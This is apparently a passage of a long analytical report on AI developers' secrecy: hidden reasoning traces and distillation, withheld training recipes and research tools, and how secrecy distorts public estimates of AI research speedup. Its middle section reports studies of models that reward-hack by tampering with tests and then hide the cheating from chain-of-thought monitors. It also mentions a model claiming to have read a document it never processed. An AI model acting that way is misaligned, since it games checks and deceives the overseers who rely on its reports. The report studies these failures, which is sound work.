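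Reconstruction partly got around this. With the weak helper, it raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score to 31.6%, compared with 19.7% from the helper's own traces, so the student must have gained something from GPT-5.4 mini. But the student still scored far below GPT-5.4 mini, which got 85.1%. Collecting 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.28.

The results with the strong helper are less impressive than they look, because R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests and anyone can read its traces. The Qwen student did equally well on JEEBench with R1's traces, and the Llama student did better with them on both tests. A rival can therefore learn a lot about reasoning from the best open model without using a closed one. By hiding its traces, a developer mainly protects its model's lead over open ones.

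Zhang and colleagues also treated R1 as if its traces were hidden, to measure how much reconstruction loses. The real traces raised the Qwen student's JEEBench score from 28.3% to 43.7%. Traces reconstructed with the weak helper and summaries of R1's reasoning raised it to 36.3%, about half the gain. Traces reconstructed without the summaries raised it only to 29.7%. The Llama student's JEEBench score also improved with the summaries but not without them. Summaries therefore seem to help a rival considerably, at least one whose own models are weak. A developer could protect itself better by showing no summaries, but its customers would then know even less about how the model reasoned.

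How reconstructed reasoning is written also affects how useful it is for training. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), student models scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500 when the model that wrote their training traces had seen the answer. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Zhang and colleagues also began with known answers, but they describe their reconstructions as mostly clean forward reasoning, which may be why the reconstructions helped. An imitator that reconstructs reasoning carelessly could easily end up with a worse model than it started with.

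Other researchers have tried to extract the hidden text itself. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports success with commercial models. *RECAST* (2026), which reconstructs reasoning from answers alone, notes that extracting the hidden text sometimes works without access to a model's parameters. Developers can close particular gaps once they know about them, but they still have to sell answers, from which others can try to reconstruct the reasoning.

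### Other defences

Developers can also limit who may use a model and how much. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict using their models' output to build competing models, but a company has to identify an offender before it can enforce its terms. Zhang and colleagues mention watermarks, statistical patterns in generated text that could later show where a student model's training data came from. Watermarks don't prevent copying, and it is unclear whether they would survive reconstruction and further training.

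Another approach is to show the reasoning but make it poor training material. Two methods from 2025, antidistillation sampling and DOGe, produce traces that lead to correct answers but are hard for a student model to imitate. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes rewriting traces in a way that preserves their information for readers. Zhang and colleagues object that an imitator can ignore the altered trace and work from the answer. This objection is weaker for hard problems, where the answer alone reveals little about how to reach it, as their own results without summaries suggest.

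Developers can also alter a model's answers. In September 2026, three US agencies recommended that companies subtly change their responses to accounts they suspect of distillation. This would reduce what an imitator gains, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and might never find out. The agencies' warning signs include new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage. An independent tester who puts thousands of benchmark questions to a new model could look much the same, and altered answers might then lower the model's measured score.

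### How much distillation explains

That advice came in a joint warning from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They believe it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

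Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their claim about Moonshot is at least possible. They say it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, to train Kimi K3, which was out by mid-July. A few weeks is far too short to train a large model from scratch, but a company can add distilled examples near the end of training.

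Officials and industry insiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. In the Reuters story on AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Each government has an interest in its own account, since the dispute is partly about whether the United States should restrict China's access further.

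The experiments fit the insiders' account somewhat better. Distillation can improve a small model a great deal, but the small model has to start from a capable base model, which someone must pretrain. According to DeepSeek, R1 itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had also said publicly in September 2024 that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, and rivals could pursue that idea without seeing any traces. But developers don't publish everything they train on, and a large company can do far more with distillation than an academic team with a few hundred dollars.

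The gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed at several months since o1, which suggests that hiding reasoning traces hasn't been enough for the leaders to steadily widen their lead. Still, the gap might have been smaller if OpenAI had shown its traces.

### The case for leaving traces alone

OpenAI's worry about training the trace proved well founded. *CoT Monitoring*, which OpenAI published in March 2025, studied reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by tampering with the tests its program has to pass. A monitor that read the traces caught far more cheating than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs. OpenAI then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this pressure made the model behave better, but under too much it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in the traces.

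Google later did something similar by accident. During a small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

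In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the difference between the runs. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

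This is a strong reason not to train the trace but a weaker reason to hide it. It supports hiding the trace because a company whose customers read the traces will come under pressure to clean them up. But the company could resist that pressure and show the raw text with a warning, or show it only to customers who agree not to train on it. Competitive advantage more easily explains why a company would refuse both options. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed to OpenAI's decision, which would have made sense for either reason alone.

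Reasoning traces may become misleading even if developers don't train them directly. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised small models only for admitting in their final output that they had cheated, but the models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. These were toy settings, but commercial developers routinely train their models' outputs.

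Future traces may also contain less of the reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report from The Information that OpenAI's Astra model would use recurrent depth to do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. This would give rivals less to distil, but it would also give OpenAI's own staff less to monitor, so the competitive and safety motives would conflict.

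### What each developer shows

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now give ordinary customers summaries instead of full traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that Claude's summary was about a fifth as long as its hidden reasoning. Zhang and colleagues put the figure for GPT-5.4 mini at roughly a quarter. OpenAI's API customers at first got nothing, but can now request a summary.

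Anthropic and Google used to show more of their models' reasoning. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, Anthropic showed the full trace when o3 was new, the most transparent policy of any large American developer at the time. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes how Google showed the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro and then replaced it with summaries. In a forum thread titled *Google Gemini Thinking downgrade*, users suspected that Google wanted to hinder competitors, and one pointed out that good traces can improve smaller models.

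DeepSeek, by contrast, showed R1's traces to every user. The feature was very popular and put pressure on Western companies to do the same, though they ended up showing only summaries. Researchers could still collect R1's traces through its commercial API in 2026. A company that releases a model's weights can't hide its traces, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. This applies to the open-weight models from Moonshot and Alibaba and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which the NSA, CISA and FBI list among the models that Moonshot distilled. American developers thus hide the traces of their best models but sometimes make those of weaker ones available.

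### What outsiders lose

Users noticed the loss when they tried to find out why a model had gone wrong. In *Massive Regression*, a complaint thread on Google's developer forum, one user wrote that Gemini's traces had often revealed that the model had misunderstood a requirement, and sometimes that it had failed to process a document but answered as if it had read it. The summaries that replaced the traces consisted mostly of statements that the model was working on the task.

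People who measure AI progress face the same problem. Suppose a new model does much better than its predecessor on a test of AI research skills in which it has to make a training program run faster. It may have found a better algorithm, remembered a published solution, or changed the code that measures the time. The reasoning trace would often show which of these happened, while the score can't. Without the trace, testers can still inspect the finished program for tampering, but OpenAI's own experiments suggest they will miss much of it.

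Even a simple mathematics score can be hard to interpret. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* examined 18 traces recovered from a Claude Opus model on the 2025 AIME and found that in nine, the model stated the answer before deriving it. The model might have seen the published solutions in training, or it might have done part of the work without writing it down. These explanations imply very different things about how good the model is at new problems.

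Outsiders may also underrate a model that fails. A model that plans a good experiment but mistypes a file name gets the same zero as one that cannot plan one at all, though its developer can probably fix the typing problem in weeks. The developer's staff can see from the traces that a higher score is close, but outsiders see only the score unless the developer gives them private access to the traces, as it may for a few evaluators.

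Missing traces make estimates of AI research ability less certain without pushing them consistently up or down. Without the trace, outsiders can't tell whether a score is too high because the model cheated or remembered the answer, or too low because it nearly succeeded. Developers still reveal how much a model thought, because they charge for hidden tokens and have to report the number. When a new model reaches the same score with half as many tokens, its developer has clearly improved something, but the token count doesn't show what.

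## Withholding training recipes and research tools

Training recipes and research tools are easier to keep secret than reasoning traces. They stay inside the company unless someone there describes them, while a model produces a new trace that its developer has to hide every time someone uses it. In the past few years, most leading developers have disclosed less and less about their recipes and tools.

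### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of layers, the learning rates, the total computation and the share of each text source in the training data. Three years later, OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4 that left all of this out.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with human feedback, a description that would have fitted most chatbots of the time. OpenAI withheld further details about the architecture, size, hardware, computation, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in the week of the report's release that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition.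 He said GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build, and many other companies wanted to do the same.

OpenAI published a curve showing that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, but it scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's training computation equalled 1. Rivals learned that such predictions were possible, but not how much computation any of the runs had used.

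### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Google's researchers invented the Transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists described to the newspaper stricter vetting meant to protect the company's edge. "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months before publication. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication, and one researcher could not imagine Google releasing the Transformer papers now.

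Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules particularly affected papers that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or reveal commercially valuable techniques. Avoiding embarrassment would explain the restriction on product weaknesses, but fear of copying better explains the one on techniques. DeepMind replied at the time that it remained committed to publishing research.

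A six-month embargo lasts about as long as rivals take to imitate a reasoning model. By the time a paper appears, the strongest rivals may already have the method or something as good, so Google gives up little by publishing it and still gets the credit.

The rules may have led some researchers to leave Google. According to figures Nolan cites from Zeki Data, a British data company, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the stricter rules. But rivals were also offering enormous pay, and DeepMind was shifting from open-ended science towards its commercial Gemini models. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, so many were probably not looking for more freedom to publish. They also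 took knowledge of Google's methods with them, which an embargo on papers can't prevent.

### What a model report contains in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. One sentence covers the data, which OpenAI describes as diverse and filtered. The second paragraph explains that reinforcement learning taught the model to reason before answering, which was already true of o1 two years earlier. The third is about comparing test scores. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists results on 40 tests and credits "big bets" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without identifying them.

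The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more informative than the card's own section. OpenAI also disclosed something about the hardware, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Together these documents give the following picture:

| Item | What OpenAI disclosed | What a rival would still want to know |
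|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | The actual amount and the mix of subjects |
| Other media | More than 1 billion images, and more than 1 million hours each of audio and video | The actual amounts, and how much they helped |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl (a large archive of web pages) and others it did not name | The other names, and the filtering rules |
| Private datasets | Third parties supplied text, images, audio and video | Who supplied them, and which were worth the money |
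| User data | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings | How OpenAI selected and used them |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models produced it | How much there was, and how OpenAI checked it |
| Reinforcement learning | It taught the model to try different strategies and recognise mistakes | The tasks, the rewards and the length of training |
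| Hardware | More than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas | How long they ran, and how efficiently |
| Architecture | The model is not a modified version of an earlier one | The design and the number of parameters |

The figure for text is imprecise because the EU's form offers only three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024, so V3 would have fallen in the same range. Lawmakers designed the summary partly to help copyright holders find out whether a developer had used their work, and it is much less useful for measuring technical progress.

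The number of GPUs doesn't reveal the training computation either:

computation = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

OpenAI has given only a lower limit for the first quantity. Suppose the chips ran at 30% to 50% of their top speed for one to four months. Even if outsiders knew how many chips OpenAI used and of which kind, their highest estimate of the training computation would be almost seven times the lowest. Without knowing how much computation OpenAI used, they can't tell how much of the improvement over GPT-5.6 came from better algorithms and how much from a larger training run.

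Some details hint at the pace of work. OpenAI collected some of the training data as late as 6 August, so at least part of the training probably took place in the month before release. The entry on synthetic data also confirms that OpenAI's earlier models helped to make the new one. But the system card's section on internal use is mostly about security, describing encryption, monitoring and an initial period of restricted access. It mentions that staff use Astra models as coding agents, but not how much faster they work with them.

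Other developers are similarly brief. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released two days before Astra, is more than 200 pages long but describes the training data and process in less than one page. It calls the data a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the previous model in the series, listed the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) named the type of chip it used for a robotics model but referred readers to another model's card for the architecture and most of the data.

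### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies to measure how much AI developers disclose (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). They used 100 yes-or-no questions and gave one point for each adequate disclosure. Of these questions, 34 are about the resources used to build a model, such as data and computation, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about how people use it and what rules apply. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores.

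The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

The averages exaggerate how much companies' behaviour changed. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged in 2025 and made several others stricter. They also added companies and relied on public documents for any company that didn't submit a report, whereas every company had submitted one in 2024. A few changes are clearly real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computation it used to train its main model, but in 2025 it withheld this information.

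The differences between subjects within the 2025 edition are better evidence, since every company faced the same questions. This is the share of points that the average company and five particular ones earned on some of them:

| Subject | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 17% | 100% |
| Size and content of the data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
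| Computation | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 44% | 100% |
| Design of the model | 38% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Rules for users | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Companies disclose the rules their customers must follow much more readily than how they train their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, while companies may withhold information about computation because they see it as a competitive advantage. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure capabilities, which makes high scores harder to interpret.

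Anyone studying the pace of research would find it particularly useful to know how much computation a developer uses for experiments as well as for the final training run. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed this. IBM also broke down the cost of one of its Granite models, which was about $10 million. The final pretraining run cost $2 million, so an outsider who knew only that figure would have missed four-fifths of the total. Of the rest, IBM spent $4 million on processing data, $2 million on finding good settings, and $2 million on post-training and related experiments.

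IBM's overall score of 95 shows that a company can disclose all this and stay in business, but IBM doesn't compete to build the most capable models. OpenAI would probably learn very little from IBM's recipe, so IBM's openness is weak evidence that a frontier developer could do the same without weakening its competitive position.

### Research tools

A company has to tell customers something about a model it sells, but it can use a research tool for years without outsiders knowing it exists. None of the index's 100 questions covers how much a developer's own AI speeds up its research.

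New laws have only partly changed this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that California requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models asks them to describe how they use a model to develop others. Neither specifies which details about internal models companies must disclose or make public.

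Companies have volunteered a few facts. OpenAI mentioned that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models, and Anthropic reported that staff felt four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues accept that more detail could help competitors. Describing where models are used in the training process might reveal a use that rivals had not thought of. Even without technical detail, news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal use might lead others to do the same.

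A developer can also sell a model but withhold some of its ability to help with research. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 described a safeguard that passes requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model instead. Customers can still use Claude to write ordinary software. But if Anthropic's own researchers work without this safeguard, they have a better research tool than the one the company sells, and outsiders who test the public version will underestimate what the internal version can do.

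### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a research tool that Google DeepMind announced on 14 May 2025, after using one of its results for over a year. It improves computer programs by trial and selection. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then chooses some of the best earlier versions from a database and gives them, with their scores, to Gemini models, which propose changes. A fast model proposes many changes and a stronger one proposes fewer, better ones. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, adds the promising ones to the database, and repeats the cycle. It keeps a variety of versions in addition to the highest-scoring one, because a mediocre version may contain an idea that proves useful later.

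This works only where a computer can score the results. Much of the engineering in AI development meets that condition, since engineers can measure how fast a program runs and check that its output is still correct.

One result concerned Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, Google can't use those processors for anything else. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for matching jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Google said in May 2025 that it had used the formula for more than a year, so it must have adopted it by May 2024. The Gemini 2.0 models in the published version of AlphaEvolve only appeared in December 2024, so an earlier version of the system probably found the formula.

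AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, a basic operation in training Gemini. This made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which is consistent with the operation taking up about a twentieth of that time. Google said such work used to take experts weeks and now took days of automated experiments. It did not say how long it had been using this improvement.

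Outsiders had a hint about the formula. In December 2023, Google DeepMind had published FunSearch, an earlier system in which a language model also improved programs by trial and selection. The company had mentioned assigning computing jobs in data centres as a practical example of a problem FunSearch could help with. A careful reader could have guessed that Google would try this, but had no way of telling whether it had worked. Customers wouldn't notice 0.7% more capacity, and benchmark scores don't show whether a training run finished 1% sooner.

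Knowing about these gains would hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the current pace. By the lead-time formula, a method that speeds up research by 1% and stays secret for a year leaves rivals less than four days behind. It mattered more that forecasters didn't know an AI system was already improving the infrastructure used to build its successors. There were few public examples of this in mid-2024, and a forecaster who knew of this one might reasonably have expected AI to speed up research sooner. The reduction from weeks of expert work to days may also matter more than the 1%, because engineers can use the same tool on the next problem.

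Google didn't explain the delay. It may have wanted to protect its lead, but the researchers also needed time to test the system on other problems, including more than 50 in mathematics. Publishing sooner would have risked letting others copy the system earlier. Within weeks of the announcement, outside programmers had used the published description to build an open-source version called OpenEvolve. But without Google's data centres and its simulator for testing new formulas, they couldn't reproduce the tool's most profitable use.

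### Secrecy between colleagues

Some companies also keep methods from their own employees. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had a policy called "information tenting", which limited who could learn about new algorithms and products. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also in the "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. One person close to the company recalled that employees had access to either everything or nothing, though OpenAI later divided access more finely.

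In an essay that same month, Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build Codex, described OpenAI as very secretive, with separate chat workspaces for people with different permissions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in a 2023 podcast interview that the company tried to limit how many people knew about each compute multiplier.

The evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, one former employee and a chief executive, and it doesn't show how widespread the practice is. The restrictions are meant to guard against foreign spies as well as competitors. A researcher who leaves knowing two of a company's ten best methods can take only those two to a competitor.

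These restrictions hurt the company, because researchers who don't know about a colleague's work may repeat it or miss a chance to combine it with their own. They also make employees less reliable sources on the company's overall progress. Someone whose team has just had a breakthrough may think the whole company is speeding up, while someone on another team may not know about the most important advance of the year. A survey of staff or a conversation with a former employee can therefore mislead outsiders even if everyone answers honestly.

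### Developers that publish their recipes

Several Chinese developers publish far more than OpenAI or Anthropic does. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gives the model's parameter count (671 billion, with 37 billion used for each token), the network's design, the learning rates and the 2.788 million GPU-hours that training took. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek explained its reinforcement learning method and described two approaches that had failed, which can save a rival months of experiments. In February 2025 it released some of its tools, including a file system and software that lets chips exchange data quickly during training.

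Other companies soon used this material. Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a network closely modelled on DeepSeek V3. It also describes a new training algorithm that Moonshot developed, so DeepSeek can learn from the report in turn. Companies with limited computing power have a particular reason to exchange results, since none of them has enough to try everything.

In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that closed methods give only temporary protection when technology changes quickly, and that a company's lasting advantage is a team that keeps learning. He said publishing earns that team respect and helps attract talented people. This fits the pattern that openness suits companies that are behind, though Liang also described openness as more a matter of culture than of business.

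Even these recipes have gaps. DeepSeek earned only 20% of the available points for describing the size and content of its data, and it did not release the data. Its well-known training cost of about $5.6 million for V3 assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, and DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

Published recipes still make progress much easier to measure. If a developer reports how much computation it used to train two successive models, outsiders can compare the growth in computation with the growth in test scores and estimate how much the developer's algorithms improved. They can do this for DeepSeek V2 and V3, because DeepSeek published the main figures for both, but not for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

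## How secrecy can make the public estimate too low

Secrecy makes public estimates of a developer's research speedup less certain, but it makes them too low only if it hides fast progress more than slow progress. That can happen if companies release models late, if outsiders credit bigger training runs with gains that came from better methods, if the fastest companies also disclose the least, or if the best evidence of a speedup would reveal too much to publish. Each of these lowers the estimate only under certain conditions, and most can also raise it.

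### Models that appear late

Suppose a developer's best internal model gains 1 point a month on a capability index. The pace then doubles to 2 points a month, but the developer releases every model six months after finishing it.

A year after the change, the internal models have gained 24 points, compared with 12 at the old pace. But the developer had finished half of that year's released models before the change, so the released models gain 6 points in the first six months and 12 in the next six. Outsiders who compare this 18-point gain with the old pace estimate a speedup of 1.5, but the true speedup is 2.

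More generally, if s is the true speedup, d the delay and T the time since the change (at least as long as the delay), then

visible speedup = s − (s − 1) × d/T

The second term shrinks as T grows, so a constant delay hides less and less. A delay that keeps growing is different. This table shows what outsiders would see if the true speedup were 2 throughout and the delay either stayed at six months or grew by half a month every month:

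| Months since the change | Visible speedup, constant delay | Visible speedup, growing delay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 36 | 1.83 | 0.83 |

With the growing delay, outsiders would think that progress had slowed. But by the third year the developer would be selling models that were two years old, and rivals would have overtaken them long before then. A company that depends on sales can probably hide a speedup like this only for a while. If the delay shrinks, outsiders would overestimate the speedup instead. If it fell from six months to one over the first year, released models would gain 28 points, a visible speedup of 2.3.

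An analyst can avoid most of the error by looking for a bend in the line instead of averaging over the whole year. From the seventh month on, released models improve at the new pace of 2 points a month, so the analyst gets the size of the speedup right but dates it six months late. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested how quickly such a bend becomes visible in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. In simulated data with a moderate amount of noise, they detected a doubling within two or three months if all models sped up. With a six-month release delay, detection would take eight or nine months.

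The same method also gave a positive result in 38% of simulations that had no acceleration. So even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would be only about 2.6 times as likely with one as without. Someone who had thought an acceleration 20% likely should raise their estimate to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

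Released models do reveal a change of pace given enough time, but early readings are much less clear. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best public score had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

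Anthropic has since published figures from which outsiders can estimate its own delay. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), posted on 4 December by the company's chief science officer, gives its record of pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a base model predicts text) and its capability index, AECI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Jiqizhixin) lists the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, score 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. The strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4, and Willison (2026) dates its release to 10 November.

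Anthropic's internal models thus passed Fable 5.2's score between August and September, about two months before customers got that model. Pretraining loss suggests a slightly longer delay, since the August model (0.238) was nearly as good as Fable 5.2 (0.237). With a constant two-month delay, a true speedup of 2 would look like 1.83 after a year. If these few points are typical, late release explains only a small part of any underestimate of Anthropic's pace, though it matters more for estimating what the company can do today.

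Internal scores can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose the developer with the six-month delay improves at a constant 12 points a year. If an analyst plots its released models by release date and then adds today's internal model at the end, the line rises by 18 points in a year, which looks like a speedup of 1.5. The extra 6 points come from the delay. To avoid this error, the analyst has to date every model by when the developer finished it.

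This matters for Mowshowitz's argument that the public models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup on Anthropic's index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Part of that increase may come from mixing the two kinds of dates rather than from a real change. With a delay of only two months, though, that error would be modest.

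### Credit given to the wrong cause

Outsiders can measure the pace correctly and still misunderstand what is behind it. Researchers combine the two sources of progress, more computation and better use of it, in one quantity:

effective computation = actual computation × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose that in one year a developer used 1.5 times as much computation and its methods became 8 times as efficient, so its effective computation grew to 12 times what it was. Outsiders who know the total but believe that the developer used 4 times as much computation would infer that its methods became only 3 times as efficient.

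The mistake affects outsiders' forecasts but not the research speedup, which counts improvement from any cause. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, better methods supplied 84% of the year's growth, but outsiders think they supplied 44%. If AI then doubles the rate at which methods improve, and computation keeps growing as before, overall progress becomes 1.84 times as fast, while outsiders would predict 1.44 times. They would also expect progress to slow sharply if the company stopped buying chips.

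Ho and colleagues show how such an estimate works in practice. They describe a model's capability C as

C = k × ln F + b

where F is the computation used in training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the training recipe. They first estimate k from families of models that share a recipe but differ in computation. Then they calculate b for each leading model and measure how fast it rises. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better methods was therefore worth as much as multiplying computation by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

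That figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three model families, all Llama models from Meta. The Llama 2 models imply that efficiency grows 4-fold a year and the Llama 3.1 models 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50. Secrecy is partly responsible for this uncertainty, because k is hard to estimate when a company doesn't publish how much computation its models took.

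Under this formula, if outsiders overestimate the computation F by a factor of m, their value for b is too low by k × ln m. This distorts the estimated yearly rise in b only if m differs between models, because a constant m lowers every b by the same amount. For example, suppose a developer used 4 × 10²⁵ operations one year and 6 × 10²⁵ the next, while outsiders guessed 12 × 10²⁵ and 18 × 10²⁵. Both guesses are three times too high, but they still give the correct 1.5-fold growth in computation.

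Suppose they guessed correctly in the first year and then guessed 16 × 10²⁵ in the second. They would think computation had grown fourfold, as in the first example. Their overestimate would have grown by a factor of about 2.7, so the gain in efficiency they inferred would be too low by the same factor, 3 instead of 8. The two factors are equal whatever the value of k. If the overestimate shrank instead, the methods would look better than they are.

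Outsiders have been overestimating how much computation Anthropic uses to train its models. Kaplan's post disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that people typically guess too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish noted that AI companies usually hide this number for competitive reasons, but thought the matter had become important enough to disclose it despite the disadvantage to Anthropic. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, so models that advance the frontier may fall below it.

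Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability. Ho and colleagues' central figures imply a smaller share. In their data, leading models gained 0.55 units of capability a year, and better algorithms alone would have supplied about 0.3, or a little over half.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An outsider who assumed that each version had a stronger base model would have been wrong. The gains must have come mostly from later stages of training, although the scores don't show how much came from better reinforcement learning and how much from more of it.

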